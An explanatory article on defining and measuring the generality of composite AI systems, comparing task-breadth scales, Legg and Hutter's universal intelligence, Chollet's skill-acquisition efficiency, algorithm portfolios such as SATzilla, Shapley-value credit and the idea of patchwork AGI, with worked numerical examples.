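# Defining and Measuring the Generality of Composite AI Systems

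## What generality means, and why a collection of systems complicates it

A composite AI system joins several AI systems, each good at a limited set of tasks, and presents them to the user as one. Generality is the range of tasks and situations a system can handle, including ones nobody built it for. Researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks, have proposed several ways to measure generality, mostly with a single program or model in mind. Composites fit these measures badly, partly because of wording and partly for more fundamental reasons.

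Suppose a company puts a chess program, a translator and a protein-folding model (a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence) behind one menu and sells them as one product. The package does three things, so by a simple count of tasks it is three times as broad as any of its parts. But the company has changed nothing inside the three programs. The chess program still cannot translate, and no part of the package can play draughts or forecast the weather. Whether the package is more general than its parts depends on the measure, and it scores quite differently on the published measures.

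Each of the three programs is a component, meaning a system that is competent on a limited set of tasks and is part of a composite. The composite is the components together with whatever connects them and assigns work to them. Here the connection is only a menu, and the customer assigns the work. If the company replaced the menu with a program that reads each request and decides which component gets it, that program would be a router. A handoff occurs when one component's output is passed to another as input. For example, a customer might upload a page from a Russian chess manual that describes a position in words, and the translator might turn the description into standard notation for the chess program to analyse.

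A composite's coverage is the set of tasks that at least one of its components can do alone. A menu, from which the customer picks a component, can do only those tasks. Routers and handoffs may let a composite do more, but they also add effort, computation, delay and error, which together make up the integration cost. The system boundary separates the system under test from outside help. It matters even for a menu, because if the customer is outside the boundary, nothing in the system can choose a component.

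Much of the experimental evidence on composites comes from groups of language models, each with a harness of prompts, tools, memory and control code that lets it act. These groups are an imperfect stand-in for the package behind the menu, because each member is already fairly general by itself.

### Task breadth

The most direct measure of generality is task breadth, the share of a stated set of tasks that a system performs to a stated standard. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale of this kind, called Levels of AGI, that classifies systems by both performance and generality. The performance levels are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill), Expert (at least the 90th), Exceptional (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Generality is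 either Narrow, for systems that handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or General, for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

A general system's level depends on how well it performs on most tasks, not on its best results. So in September 2023 Morris and colleagues classed the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure model AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI", and ChatGPT, which could not match Stockfish at chess or AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, as "Emerging AGI". Under the same definitions, the package behind the menu is still Narrow, because its three tasks are a clearly scoped set.

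One entry in their table suggests the opposite. Under "General Non-AI" they list Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where customers post small jobs for human workers. Morris and colleagues call this composite general without asking whether any one worker could do every job. This fits their principle that a definition of AGI should consider capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. But the example gives little support for calling the package general, because every component of Mechanical Turk is a person and therefore already general.

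Morris and colleagues do not fix the list of tasks, the proportion a system must pass, or whether some tasks should be compulsory. They think the proportion should be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses what to test with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. A composite with fixed membership is at a disadvantage on a test that keeps growing, because it will fail any new task that the three programs cannot do until somebody installs a fourth that can.

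A column with only two values is also coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and propose five levels above zero.

| Degree | What the agent can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 Null value | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 Single speciality | One specific task, with no carry-over even to closely related domains | AlphaGo, the Go-playing program |
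| G.2 Task domain mastery | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Different domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 Fully general | All human cognitive tasks | None |

Taken literally, this scale rates the package highly. The chess program alone is at G.1, with AlphaGo. With the translator added, the composite operates in domains that need logical and linguistic abilities, which meets the definition of G.3. A menu and two or three specialists thus reach the same degree as ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel probably wouldn't accept this, but their wording allows it, because the definition of G.3 mentions only successful operation and not the carry-over between domains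 mentioned in the definition of G.1. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between Narrow and General in the Morris table, for a diverse and complex set of tasks across several domains, and the package could plausibly go there too. So three scales based on counting tasks place the same product differently.

All three assume that a tester can give a task to "the system" and grade the output. This works for a single model, but in a composite, someone or something must first choose which component gets the task. If the tester picks the component from a menu, such as the translator for translation items, the score equals the coverage. If a router picks, its mistakes lower the score. Either score is fair to report, but they describe different systems, because the first includes the tester as the router.

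The metacognitive tasks reveal a similar gap. Morris and colleagues want an AGI test to include knowing when to ask for help, which requires a single model to have some information about its own limits. In a composite, the router needs information about the other components' limits, but the three programs behind the menu have no information about one another.

### Performance over all environments

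Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing a list of tasks by including, in effect, all of them. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that takes in actions and sends back observations and a reward: a board game, a maze, a bet on the toss of two coins. Their measure is a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

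The symbols read as follows:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. The agent itself is a rule, or policy, that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, also a rule, which takes the history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
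- $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments heavily to build in Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. An agent that follows this rule should then score higher on average, even if it sometimes does worse.

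They consider Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its value for chess is very high, but chess has little weight in the sum and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments, so its total is very low. They compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, takes the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost everywhere. The package behind the menu scores hardly higher than Deep Blue, because translation and protein folding, like chess, presumably take long descriptions and so add only two more tiny terms to the sum.

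A little algebra shows how much a composite could gain at best without handoffs. Call the components $\pi_1, \pi_2$ and so on, and imagine a perfect router that sends each environment, from the first move, to whichever component earns most there. Then:

$$\max_i \Upsilon(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \max_i V_\mu^{\pi_i} \;\le\; \sum_i \Upsilon(\pi_i)$$

The middle expression is the composite's score, which is at least the best component's score and at most the sum of all the components' scores. In practice it is less than the sum, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, and adding the components' scores counts that reward once for each component.

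The weak point is the assumption of a perfect router. A composite formally qualifies as a policy $\pi$, since Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings. But no agent is told in advance which environment it is in, so a real router has to infer this from the history, and any reward it misses in the meantime lowers the composite's score. The formula also gives the entire history to one policy, whereas a component usually sees only its own part. When the router switches from the translator to the chess program, any information the translator gathered about the customer's problem is lost unless the system passes it on. If there is no router and the customer chooses components from a menu, then either the policy includes the customer or there is no policy. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't settle where to draw the boundary, because it allows $\pi$ to be a human who pushes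 buttons on a keyboard.

The low grade depends on a weighting that critics have disputed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. It also objects that the result depends on the choice of reference computer. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the simplest problems get a very high weight, and that the formula uses simplicity in place of an actual measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter accept that nobody can compute $K$ exactly. The weighting nearly decides a composite's grade in advance, because a collection of specialists in complicated tasks must score low whatever else is true of it. Anyone who rejects the weighting therefore has no reason to accept the low grade.

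### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that measuring skill, over any number of tasks, does not measure intelligence. Developers can produce skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His example is a lookup table that stores a dense enough sample of the situations in a video game, with a good response to each. The table will play well but have almost no capacity to deal with anything new.

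He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, that is, how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. In simplified form:

$$I \approx \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left( \omega_T\, \theta_T \cdot \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T} \right)$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in a scope that the tester chooses. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on solving it. The other quantities are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The priors $P_T$ are the share of that program which the system contains before training. The experience $E_T$ is the relevant information that training supplies and that is new to the system when it arrives. The generalisation difficulty $GD_T$ is the share of the program that would still have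 to be written, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. It is zero when the simplest way to succeed in training also succeeds in the test. Chollet's full version also takes an expectation over possible courses of training, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required skill scores lower.

In a hypothetical example, two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first system and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second. The first is therefore twice as efficient, although both would score the same on a test of skill alone.

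The package scores close to zero on skill-acquisition efficiency. The chess program already has all the knowledge it needs, so it has no generalising left to do and contributes almost nothing to the score, however well it plays. The same is true of the translator and the protein model if the company ships them frozen. In Chollet's vocabulary all three are skill programs, the output of learning that happened elsewhere, and no part of the package could produce a fourth skill program. Buying a ready-made expert therefore increases task breadth without raising skill-acquisition efficiency. It can even lower efficiency if the composite already contained a learner that could have picked up the task unaided, because the bought knowledge now counts as a prior.

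Suppose instead that some components do learn. Chollet's formalism describes one learner with a single internal state and a single rule that updates it after each piece of feedback. A composite may have several states and several update rules, and some components may have no update rule at all. The formula also treats anything stored in one component as available to the whole system. If a Russian chess lesson passes through the translator's memory, the formula counts the composite as having its content, even though the chess program, the only component that could use the lesson, never received it.

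Chollet notes that his measure barely penalises built-in knowledge (priors) that is irrelevant to the task, apart from some overhead for indexing and retrieval. This overhead is minor for a single model, but it matters in a composite of a thousand components, where the router's only function is to find the relevant one.

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, complain that Chollet offers no practical way to quantify generalisation difficulty, and propose the g-index to do so. The system under test receives a task in English and must write a program as a graph of ready-made nodes, each of which can wrap any process. A scoring function compares the graph with a reference solution, and a task counts as harder the further its solution lies from the nearest ones in the training set. The g-index in effect measures how well the system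 connects components, and the nodes themselves earn no credit, so it measures the builder of a composite rather than the composite.

### Transfer

Transfer is the degree to which learning one task improves performance or learning on another. Someone who knows chess learns draughts faster than a complete beginner, but a separate chess program and draughts program gain nothing from each other, however similar the games are. Transfer can also fail within one agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned a centimetre-scale task such as surgical suturing but fails at a kilometre-scale one such as urban planning.

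None of the measures above captures it directly. Task breadth records which tasks a system can do and ignores how it came to do them. Legg and Hutter score each environment separately, with a history that starts from nothing, so what an agent learns in one never helps it in another. Chollet resets the learner to a blank state before each new task, for simplicity, though he says that one could extend the scheme to lifelong learning. The nearest thing to a formula for transfer is his generalisation difficulty from one task to another:

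$$GD_{T_1 \to T_2} = \frac{H(Sol_{T_2} \mid Sol_{T_1})}{H(Sol_{T_2})}$$

Here $H(Sol_{T_2})$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a solution to the second task, and the numerator is the length of the shortest such program that may use the solution to the first task as input. A value near 0 means that the first solution supplies almost everything needed for the second, and a value near 1 means that it does not help. But the formula compares solutions without taking learners into account. Chess and draughts may be close by this measure even if a composite has no channel through which learning one could help it learn the other. One possible channel is a shared world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, which several components could consult and update.

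### Adding up the parts

The remaining terms describe how a composite's score compares with the scores of its components. Suppose the chess program alone passes 10 items on a 30-item test, and the translator alone passes a different 10. The pair is additive if it passes 20. It is subadditive if it passes fewer, for example 17 because the router sends three translation items to the chess program. It is superadditive if it passes more, for example 22 because handoffs let the pair solve two items, such as the position described in Russian prose, that neither could solve alone.

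Overlap can also produce subadditivity even when nothing fails. Two translators that pass the same 10 items pass only 10 together. The terms make sense only for scores that can be added, which excludes levels such as "Expert" or G.2. Averages can be added, but they can mislead. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent on a range of human cognitive abilities, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an arithmetic mean over abilities hides imbalance, so a few narrow strengths can look like general progress. A composite built one specialist at a time can be extremely imbalanced.

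People who disagree about whether such a composite is general tend to hold one of four views. On the coverage view, generality is the sum of what the parts cover, so a large enough collection of specialists is general. This is close to Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a set of services. On the integration view, generality depends on how hard it is to join the parts, and the hypothesis of a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability comes from many narrower agents working together, holds only if joining them stays easy. On the world-model view, a collection becomes general only when its parts share a model of the world that lets them cope with situations none of them has met. On the builder view, generality belongs to whatever makes the parts, such as an engineer, a company or a learning algorithm. Chollet's argument about who deserves the credit for a skill leads to this view.

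## The view that generality is the sum of what the parts cover

On the coverage view, a collection of narrow systems is general once it contains a competent component for nearly every task, however narrow each component is. People usually judge organisations the same way. For example, they consider a large hospital able to treat nearly any illness even though none of its doctors can.

### General intelligence as a set of services

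The fullest defence of this view is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Studies of advanced AI had mostly imagined it as a single agent, something like a mind that pursues goals. Drexler pointed out that actual AI systems were quite unlike minds. Companies were deploying a growing range of services, such as translation, image recognition and internet search. He argued that the range could grow to include engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning, and that the whole collection would then amount to general intelligence. Some of the services might be agents, but none would need to be general.

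Drexler's argument depends on separating what a system does from how it does it, as is standard in software engineering. He starts from a behaviour and asks what could produce it, and several specialised programs are as good an answer as one large one. This is close to Morris and colleagues' principle that capabilities count, not processes. Someone who accepts that principle can't deny that a collection is general merely because it is a collection, and would have to name a task it fails.

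Drexler also gives a reason to expect broad systems to be collections. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another, so different people can learn them in parallel, and a company would gain little by merging the daily work of all four. He says that putting them inside one opaque system would only rebuild the division of labour where nobody can see it. His example is a machine-translation system from 2017 in which a managing component passes fragments of sentences to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The networks began with the same design, and each specialised during training in particular features of grammar or meaning. This example supports him only in part, because the networks learned together as parts of one system, whereas the chess program and the translator behind a menu were unrelated until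 somebody packaged them together.

A large collection also needs a way to find the right component. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region like a tile, and gaps between the tiles are tasks that no service can yet do. He suggests building something like this space with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to things so that similar things get similar lists. The system would embed requests and services in the same space and pick a service near each request. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on a single processor. The online retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products, but a shopper can ignore a poor recommendation, while a task sent to the wrong service probably fails. Drexler expects that training could make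 distance in the space predict how well a service would perform, and he offers this as a direction for experiments.

Drexler wrote all this before large language models had shown how much one system could do. He has since acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thinks this significantly weakens, but does not defeat, his argument that one broad system would be more complicated to build than a collection of specialised ones. He stands by the overall account because developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. But a composite that contains a language model may have wide coverage mostly because of that one component, so it is poor evidence that narrow parts can add up to something general.

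Drexler's full claim concerns services that are broad, extensible and integrated. The coverage view keeps only the breadth, and breadth has an exact definition.

### Coverage as a union

Let $T$ be a stated set of equally weighted tasks, and let $S_i$ be the tasks in it that component $i$ can do alone. A collection $G$ then has the task breadth

$$b(G) = \frac{1}{|T|}\,\Bigl|\bigcup_{i \in G} S_i\Bigr|$$

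where the bars stand for the number of tasks in a set. The union includes each task once, however many components can do it, so any overlap makes coverage smaller than the sum of the components' scores.

Suppose a test has 100 equally weighted tasks, of which 80 need one skill and 20 need two skills in sequence. Component A can do 30 of the 80 single-skill tasks, B can do 30 and C can do 20, and 10 of these tasks can be done by both A and B. The three scores add up to 80, but the coverage is 70 because the sum counts the shared tasks twice. Of the remaining 30 tasks, 10 need a single skill that no component has. The other 20 need two skills, and they count as uncovered even if A can do the first half of one and C the second, because coverage doesn't include tasks that require one component to hand work to another.

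The union also produces diminishing returns. If A comes first it adds 30 tasks, and B then adds only 20. More generally, suppose a collection $H$ contains every component of a smaller collection $G$. A new component $i$ adds at least as much to $G$ as to $H$:

$$b(G \cup \{i\}) - b(G) \;\ge\; b(H \cup \{i\}) - b(H)$$

This is because any task that $i$ adds to $H$ is one that no component in $H$ can do, so no component in $G$ can do it either. A component can still add more than the one before it, as when a broad component follows a narrow one. But if a builder always picks the component that adds the most, each gain is no larger than the last, as with the 30, 20 and 20 here.

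This assumes that every task reaches a component that can do it. If the router instead misassigns one task in ten, and misassigned tasks fail, the composite passes 63 of the 70 tasks it covers. Its best component passes only 30, so the composite would still come out ahead as long as the router placed more than 30 of the 70 correctly, or about 43 per cent. Overlap between components narrows this margin. If one component alone could do 60 of the 70, the router would have to place about 86 per cent correctly to match it.

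Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the score from using the best component in each environment is likewise only an upper bound, and sometimes even an ideal router falls well short of it. Imagine two environments with the same weight $w$ that look identical until after the first move. One pays a reward of 1 if the first move is left, the other pays 1 if it is right, and neither pays anything else. One component always goes left and another always goes right. Using the best component in each environment would earn $w$ twice, or $2w$. But the system has to move before it has any information about which environment it is in. If its router picks the left-going component with probability $p$, the system earns

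$$w\,p + w\,(1-p) = w$$

whatever $p$ is. That is half the bound, and exactly what either component earns alone. No improvement to the router would help, because the information it needs arrives only after the choice.

### Portfolios of logic solvers

Routers do better when they can examine a task before committing to a component. The clearest test of this with narrow parts comes from propositional satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver tries to determine whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Solvers have complementary strengths. Some search systematically and can prove that no such assignment exists. Others start from a guess and adjust it step by step, which often finds a solution quickly but can never prove that there is none.

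In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) describe a composite of such solvers, known as an algorithm portfolio. To build it, they run every candidate solver on a set of training problems and record its performance. They also compute 48 features of each problem, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the results of very short trial runs. They use these data to fit a statistical model for each solver that predicts its performance from the features. They then search for the subset of solvers that works best with these imperfect predictions.

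Given a new problem, SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds to solve easy cases. It then computes the features, predicts how each solver would do and runs the most promising one. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next best. If the features take more than a minute to compute, it uses a backup solver that its builders chose beforehand.

On a mixture of random, handmade and industrial problems, with 20 minutes of computing time per problem, the best single solver solved 62.9 per cent and SATzilla solved 92.9 per cent. These percentages exclude problems that no solver could solve in that time, so a perfect router that used no computing time would score 100 per cent. SATzilla thus lost about 7 per cent of its components' coverage, close to the 10 per cent in the example of 100 tasks.

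Breadth made the routing harder. A version that Xu and colleagues trained only on handmade problems solved 95.6 per cent of them, while the version trained on the whole mixture solved 88.0 per cent of the same problems. Adding a component can also lower the score when the router is imperfect, which the union formula does not allow for, because the router has one more way to go wrong. For the mixture, the automatic search kept only 11 of the 19 available solvers.

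*Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) repeated the exercise with solvers from the 2011 SAT competition. It compared a newer SATzilla with its best single component and with an oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks the best component for each problem. This table gives the share of all problems solved in each category.

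| Category | Components available | Best component alone | SATzilla 2011 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 18 | 71.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Crafted | 15 | 49.7% | 66.0% | 73.7% |
| Random | 9 | 60.3% | 80.8% | 82.0% |

On random problems SATzilla closed about 94 per cent of the gap between the best component and the oracle, but on application problems, which come from practical uses, it closed only about 29 per cent. Xu and colleagues note that most solvers in the application category perform alike because so many descend from one design, MiniSAT. With that much overlap, a router has to solve about 85 per cent of the covered problems just to equal the best component. The 2009 version of SATzilla, a composite of 18 solvers, solved 70.3 per cent of the application problems, fewer than its best component solved alone.

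Xu, Hutter and colleagues wrote in a note on their competition entry, SATzilla, that the state of the art in SAT solving is the solver anyone can build automatically from the entrants, not the competition's winner. Holders of the coverage view would welcome this conclusion, and results on logic problems support it. But every component of SATzilla does the same kind of job, so the system is broad only within one domain. People can translate scheduling, planning and hardware-checking problems into SAT, which widens its use considerably, but the translation happens outside the system.

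### Crediting the components

Because coverage is a union, no component has a fixed amount of it to contribute. What a component adds depends on what else is in the collection. Rahwan and Michalak (2013) proposed to settle the matter with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, compare it with two simpler measures. A component's standalone score is what it achieves by itself. Its marginal contribution is the amount by which the collection's score drops if somebody removes it. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the components could join:

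$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Bigl[v\bigl(P_i^{\sigma} \cup \{i\}\bigr) - v\bigl(P_i^{\sigma}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $\sigma$ runs over all $n!$ joining orders, $P_i^{\sigma}$ is the set of components that join before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the score of a collection. In the example of 100 tasks, A adds 30 tasks in the half of the orders where it joins before B and 20 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 25.

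| Component | Standalone score | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Only the Shapley column adds up to the coverage. When coverage is the score, the Shapley value splits one point for each task equally among the components that can do it, because each of them is equally likely to be added first and be credited with the task. A gets 20 points for the tasks that only it can do and 5 for the 10 tasks it shares with B.

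The difference between the measures matters most when components are near-copies. If a builder adds an exact duplicate of C, the marginal contribution of both copies falls to zero, although the system would lose 20 tasks if both were removed. Fréchette and colleagues found this effect in the crafted track of the 2014 SAT competition, where two versions of a solver called Riss each solved 172 problems. Each had a marginal contribution of zero but a Shapley value of about 6.9.

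In their figures for that year's random track, the sum of the solvers' scores is far larger than the union. Ten solvers attempted 225 problems. Their standalone scores add up to about 836, while their Shapley values add up to about 135, the number of problems that at least one of them solved. Their marginal contributions add up to only 22. The best solver, dimetheus, solved 115 alone, and the other nine together added 20 more. A portfolio like this is strongly subadditive when measured against the sum of its components' scores. Xu and colleagues describe portfolios as making a whole greater than the sum of its parts, which is right in the usual sense of the phrase, because SATzilla beats every one of its components.

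Shapley values also identify useful components that rank low on their own. In the application track of the 2013 competition, minipure ranked third from last of 28 solvers on its own, with 156 problems solved, but second by Shapley value. Its marginal contribution was about one problem, so most of its credit came from problems that a few other solvers could also solve but most could not. Such specialists matter on the coverage view, but a contest that rewards only standalone scores discourages people from building them.

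These values assume an oracle router. Fréchette and colleagues warn that a real router may be unable to make use of a solver with a positive Shapley value, and Xu and colleagues prefer to measure each solver's marginal contribution to a working portfolio. They too found that the solvers that contributed most were often not the best overall, and often used novel strategies to solve problems that the other solvers did not. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff and colleagues object that the ordinary Shapley value penalises older algorithms that were a real advance when they appeared but have since been overtaken, and they propose a version that accounts for this.

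### Tasks that nobody listed

Coverage is always measured against a list of tasks that somebody has to write. The composite in the example passes up to 70 of 100 tasks, and critics of the coverage view can fairly ask what that implies about a task outside those 100. This is the main question for a system that is supposed to handle situations nobody built it for.

A defender has a partial answer. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool, then the 70% pass rate is also an estimate for the whole pool, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. SATzilla meets this standard within its domain. It won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT competition on problems chosen by the organisers, and in the 2011 experiments its builders always tested it on problems held back from training. But those problems came from the same categories as the training problems. The estimate applies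 only to the pool, so it doesn't cover tasks such as translating a letter, for which a composite of SAT solvers has no component.

Drexler replies that the collection can grow, which is why he calls the services extensible. A task that no existing service covers can go to a service that develops new ones, though the first time this causes a delay and takes extra data and computation. This is a serious reply, but it doesn't justify the coverage score, because a composite with such a service scores the same as one without it if both cover the same 70 tasks.

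## The view that generality depends on the cost of joining the parts

In the example of 100 tasks, the components cover 70, and 20 of the other 30 need two skills in sequence. Suppose the components have all the skills those 20 tasks need, but nothing connects them. On the integration view, how general the collection is depends on how easily and reliably its parts can pass work to one another, so the same three components might be a set of separate tools or a fairly general system.

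### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually. An agent here is an AI system that can act, for example by searching the web or running code. The network sends each task to the agent with the best skills or tools for it, and splits up tasks that no agent can do alone. Gharbawi describes much the same idea in *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, with agents that each specialise in narrow tasks.

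Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, plans and assigns the work. It asks Agent B for data, and B uses a search tool to find market news and company filings. Agent C, a specialist in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using C's figures and the market news. A then combines the results into a summary. The group can do financial analysis, although none of the four agents can do it alone.

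These agents are probably much less narrow than a chess program. They are usually language models with different harnesses, and Tomašev and colleagues say that a harness built for one field often makes an agent worse at others, so they end up as specialists. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call the specialisation in today's AI collectives "often superficial", because it often amounts to giving a generalist model a particular prompt. They add that the gains often come from running agents in parallel. The example is therefore better evidence that generalist models can divide up work than that narrow programs can.

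The agents also need a way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues call shared protocols a "critical enabler" of the patchwork. They name two, the Model Context Protocol, which standardises how models connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which standardises how agents communicate with each other. These standards let one agent find and use another's skills without an engineer connecting the pair by hand. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

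They expect the timing of general capability to depend on transaction costs, the costs of deploying agents and having them interact. If these costs stay high, the network will remain sparse and general capability will arrive later. If standards cut them to almost nothing, the network could grow more complex very quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can build safeguards. They call this "hyper-adoption". A better orchestrator could also cause a sudden rise in general capability by finding combinations of existing agents that the previous one missed. They accept that the change might be gradual, and that it might happen without any orchestrator if agents can find one another and buy each other's skills.

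People can be parts of a patchwork too. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this arguably makes the idea trivial, because a system may easily reach general capability with human help. Their answer therefore depends on who directs the work. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and use people only for narrow expert jobs or physical tasks, the collective still counts as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense".

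They would recognise a patchwork AGI as a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. This test is stricter than the coverage view's. In the example, the 70 covered tasks would not be evidence of a patchwork AGI, because some component can already do each of them. Only the 20 two-skill tasks could be.

They expected a patchwork first partly because single agents were still weak, noting that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person three hours. That evidence quickly became dated. In May 2026 the research organisation METR reported, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Such progress does less to weaken their economic argument, which is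 that a cheap specialist will often be good enough, so businesses will not pay for the strongest model on every job.

### Which problems divide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more ambitious version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. No present-day group qualifies, but Bostrom thought that existing groups increase intelligence in the same way. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes his examples, which include firms, gossip networks, academic communities and humankind. But the parts of these groups, like those of Mechanical Turk, are people, who are already general.

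According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the book, such groups do best on problems whose parts people can work on in parallel and verify independently, such as building a space shuttle. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* similarly says that companies can design every part of a smartphone because the work breaks into many parallel, human-sized pieces. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the book, gives a case where dividing the work hardly helps. If ten people look for the same fact online, they will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas someone who worked ten times as fast would need a tenth of the time.

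The financial report meets Bostrom's conditions only partly. Its steps mostly run in sequence, since C can't start until B has found the filings, and D needs C's figures. Some steps are also harder to verify than others. A person could check C's figures against the filings fairly easily, but checking that B missed no important filing means redoing much of the search.

A group can improve by adding members or by organising them better, which may mean integrating them more tightly. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) compares a single AGI with a group of AI systems that cooperate much as people do and together do the same amount of intellectual work. He distinguishes such groups from Drexler's services because every member is generally intelligent and can take on different roles. The single AGI's developers train its modules together on one objective, so the modules fit together closely.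 Ngo thinks this probably makes them more efficient, and for the same reason he expects a person with a brain twice as large to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

But tight integration makes a system harder to change. Ngo says that a collective can redesign its own rules for sharing information, whereas the modules of a single AGI fit together rigidly. This matters for a composite that is meant to grow, because adding a component might force its builders to retrain the old ones. Loose collectives have a different training problem, since it is hard to tell which member deserves credit when the group succeeds. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson doubts that rigidity will be much of a limit, because many of the reasons human brains are hard to modify don't apply to AI. He also doubts that there is a sharp line between one AI and several. If he is right,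 integration is a matter of degree, and it is useful to ask how much a composite loses at each join.

### What a handoff is worth

Losses at the joins are easy to calculate in the example. Suppose that on each of the 20 two-skill tasks, each component does its own step correctly with probability 0.9, and the handoff between them works with probability $h$. If these chances are independent, a task succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 \times h$, and the composite's expected score is

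$$70 + 20 \times 0.9^2 \times h = 70 + 16.2h$$

| Handoff success $h$ | Two-skill tasks solved | Expected total | Compared with the components' summed scores (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | Subadditive |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 78.1 | Subadditive |
| 0.62 | 10.0 | 80.0 | About equal |
| 0.9 | 14.6 | 84.6 | Superadditive |
| 1 | 16.2 | 86.2 | Superadditive |

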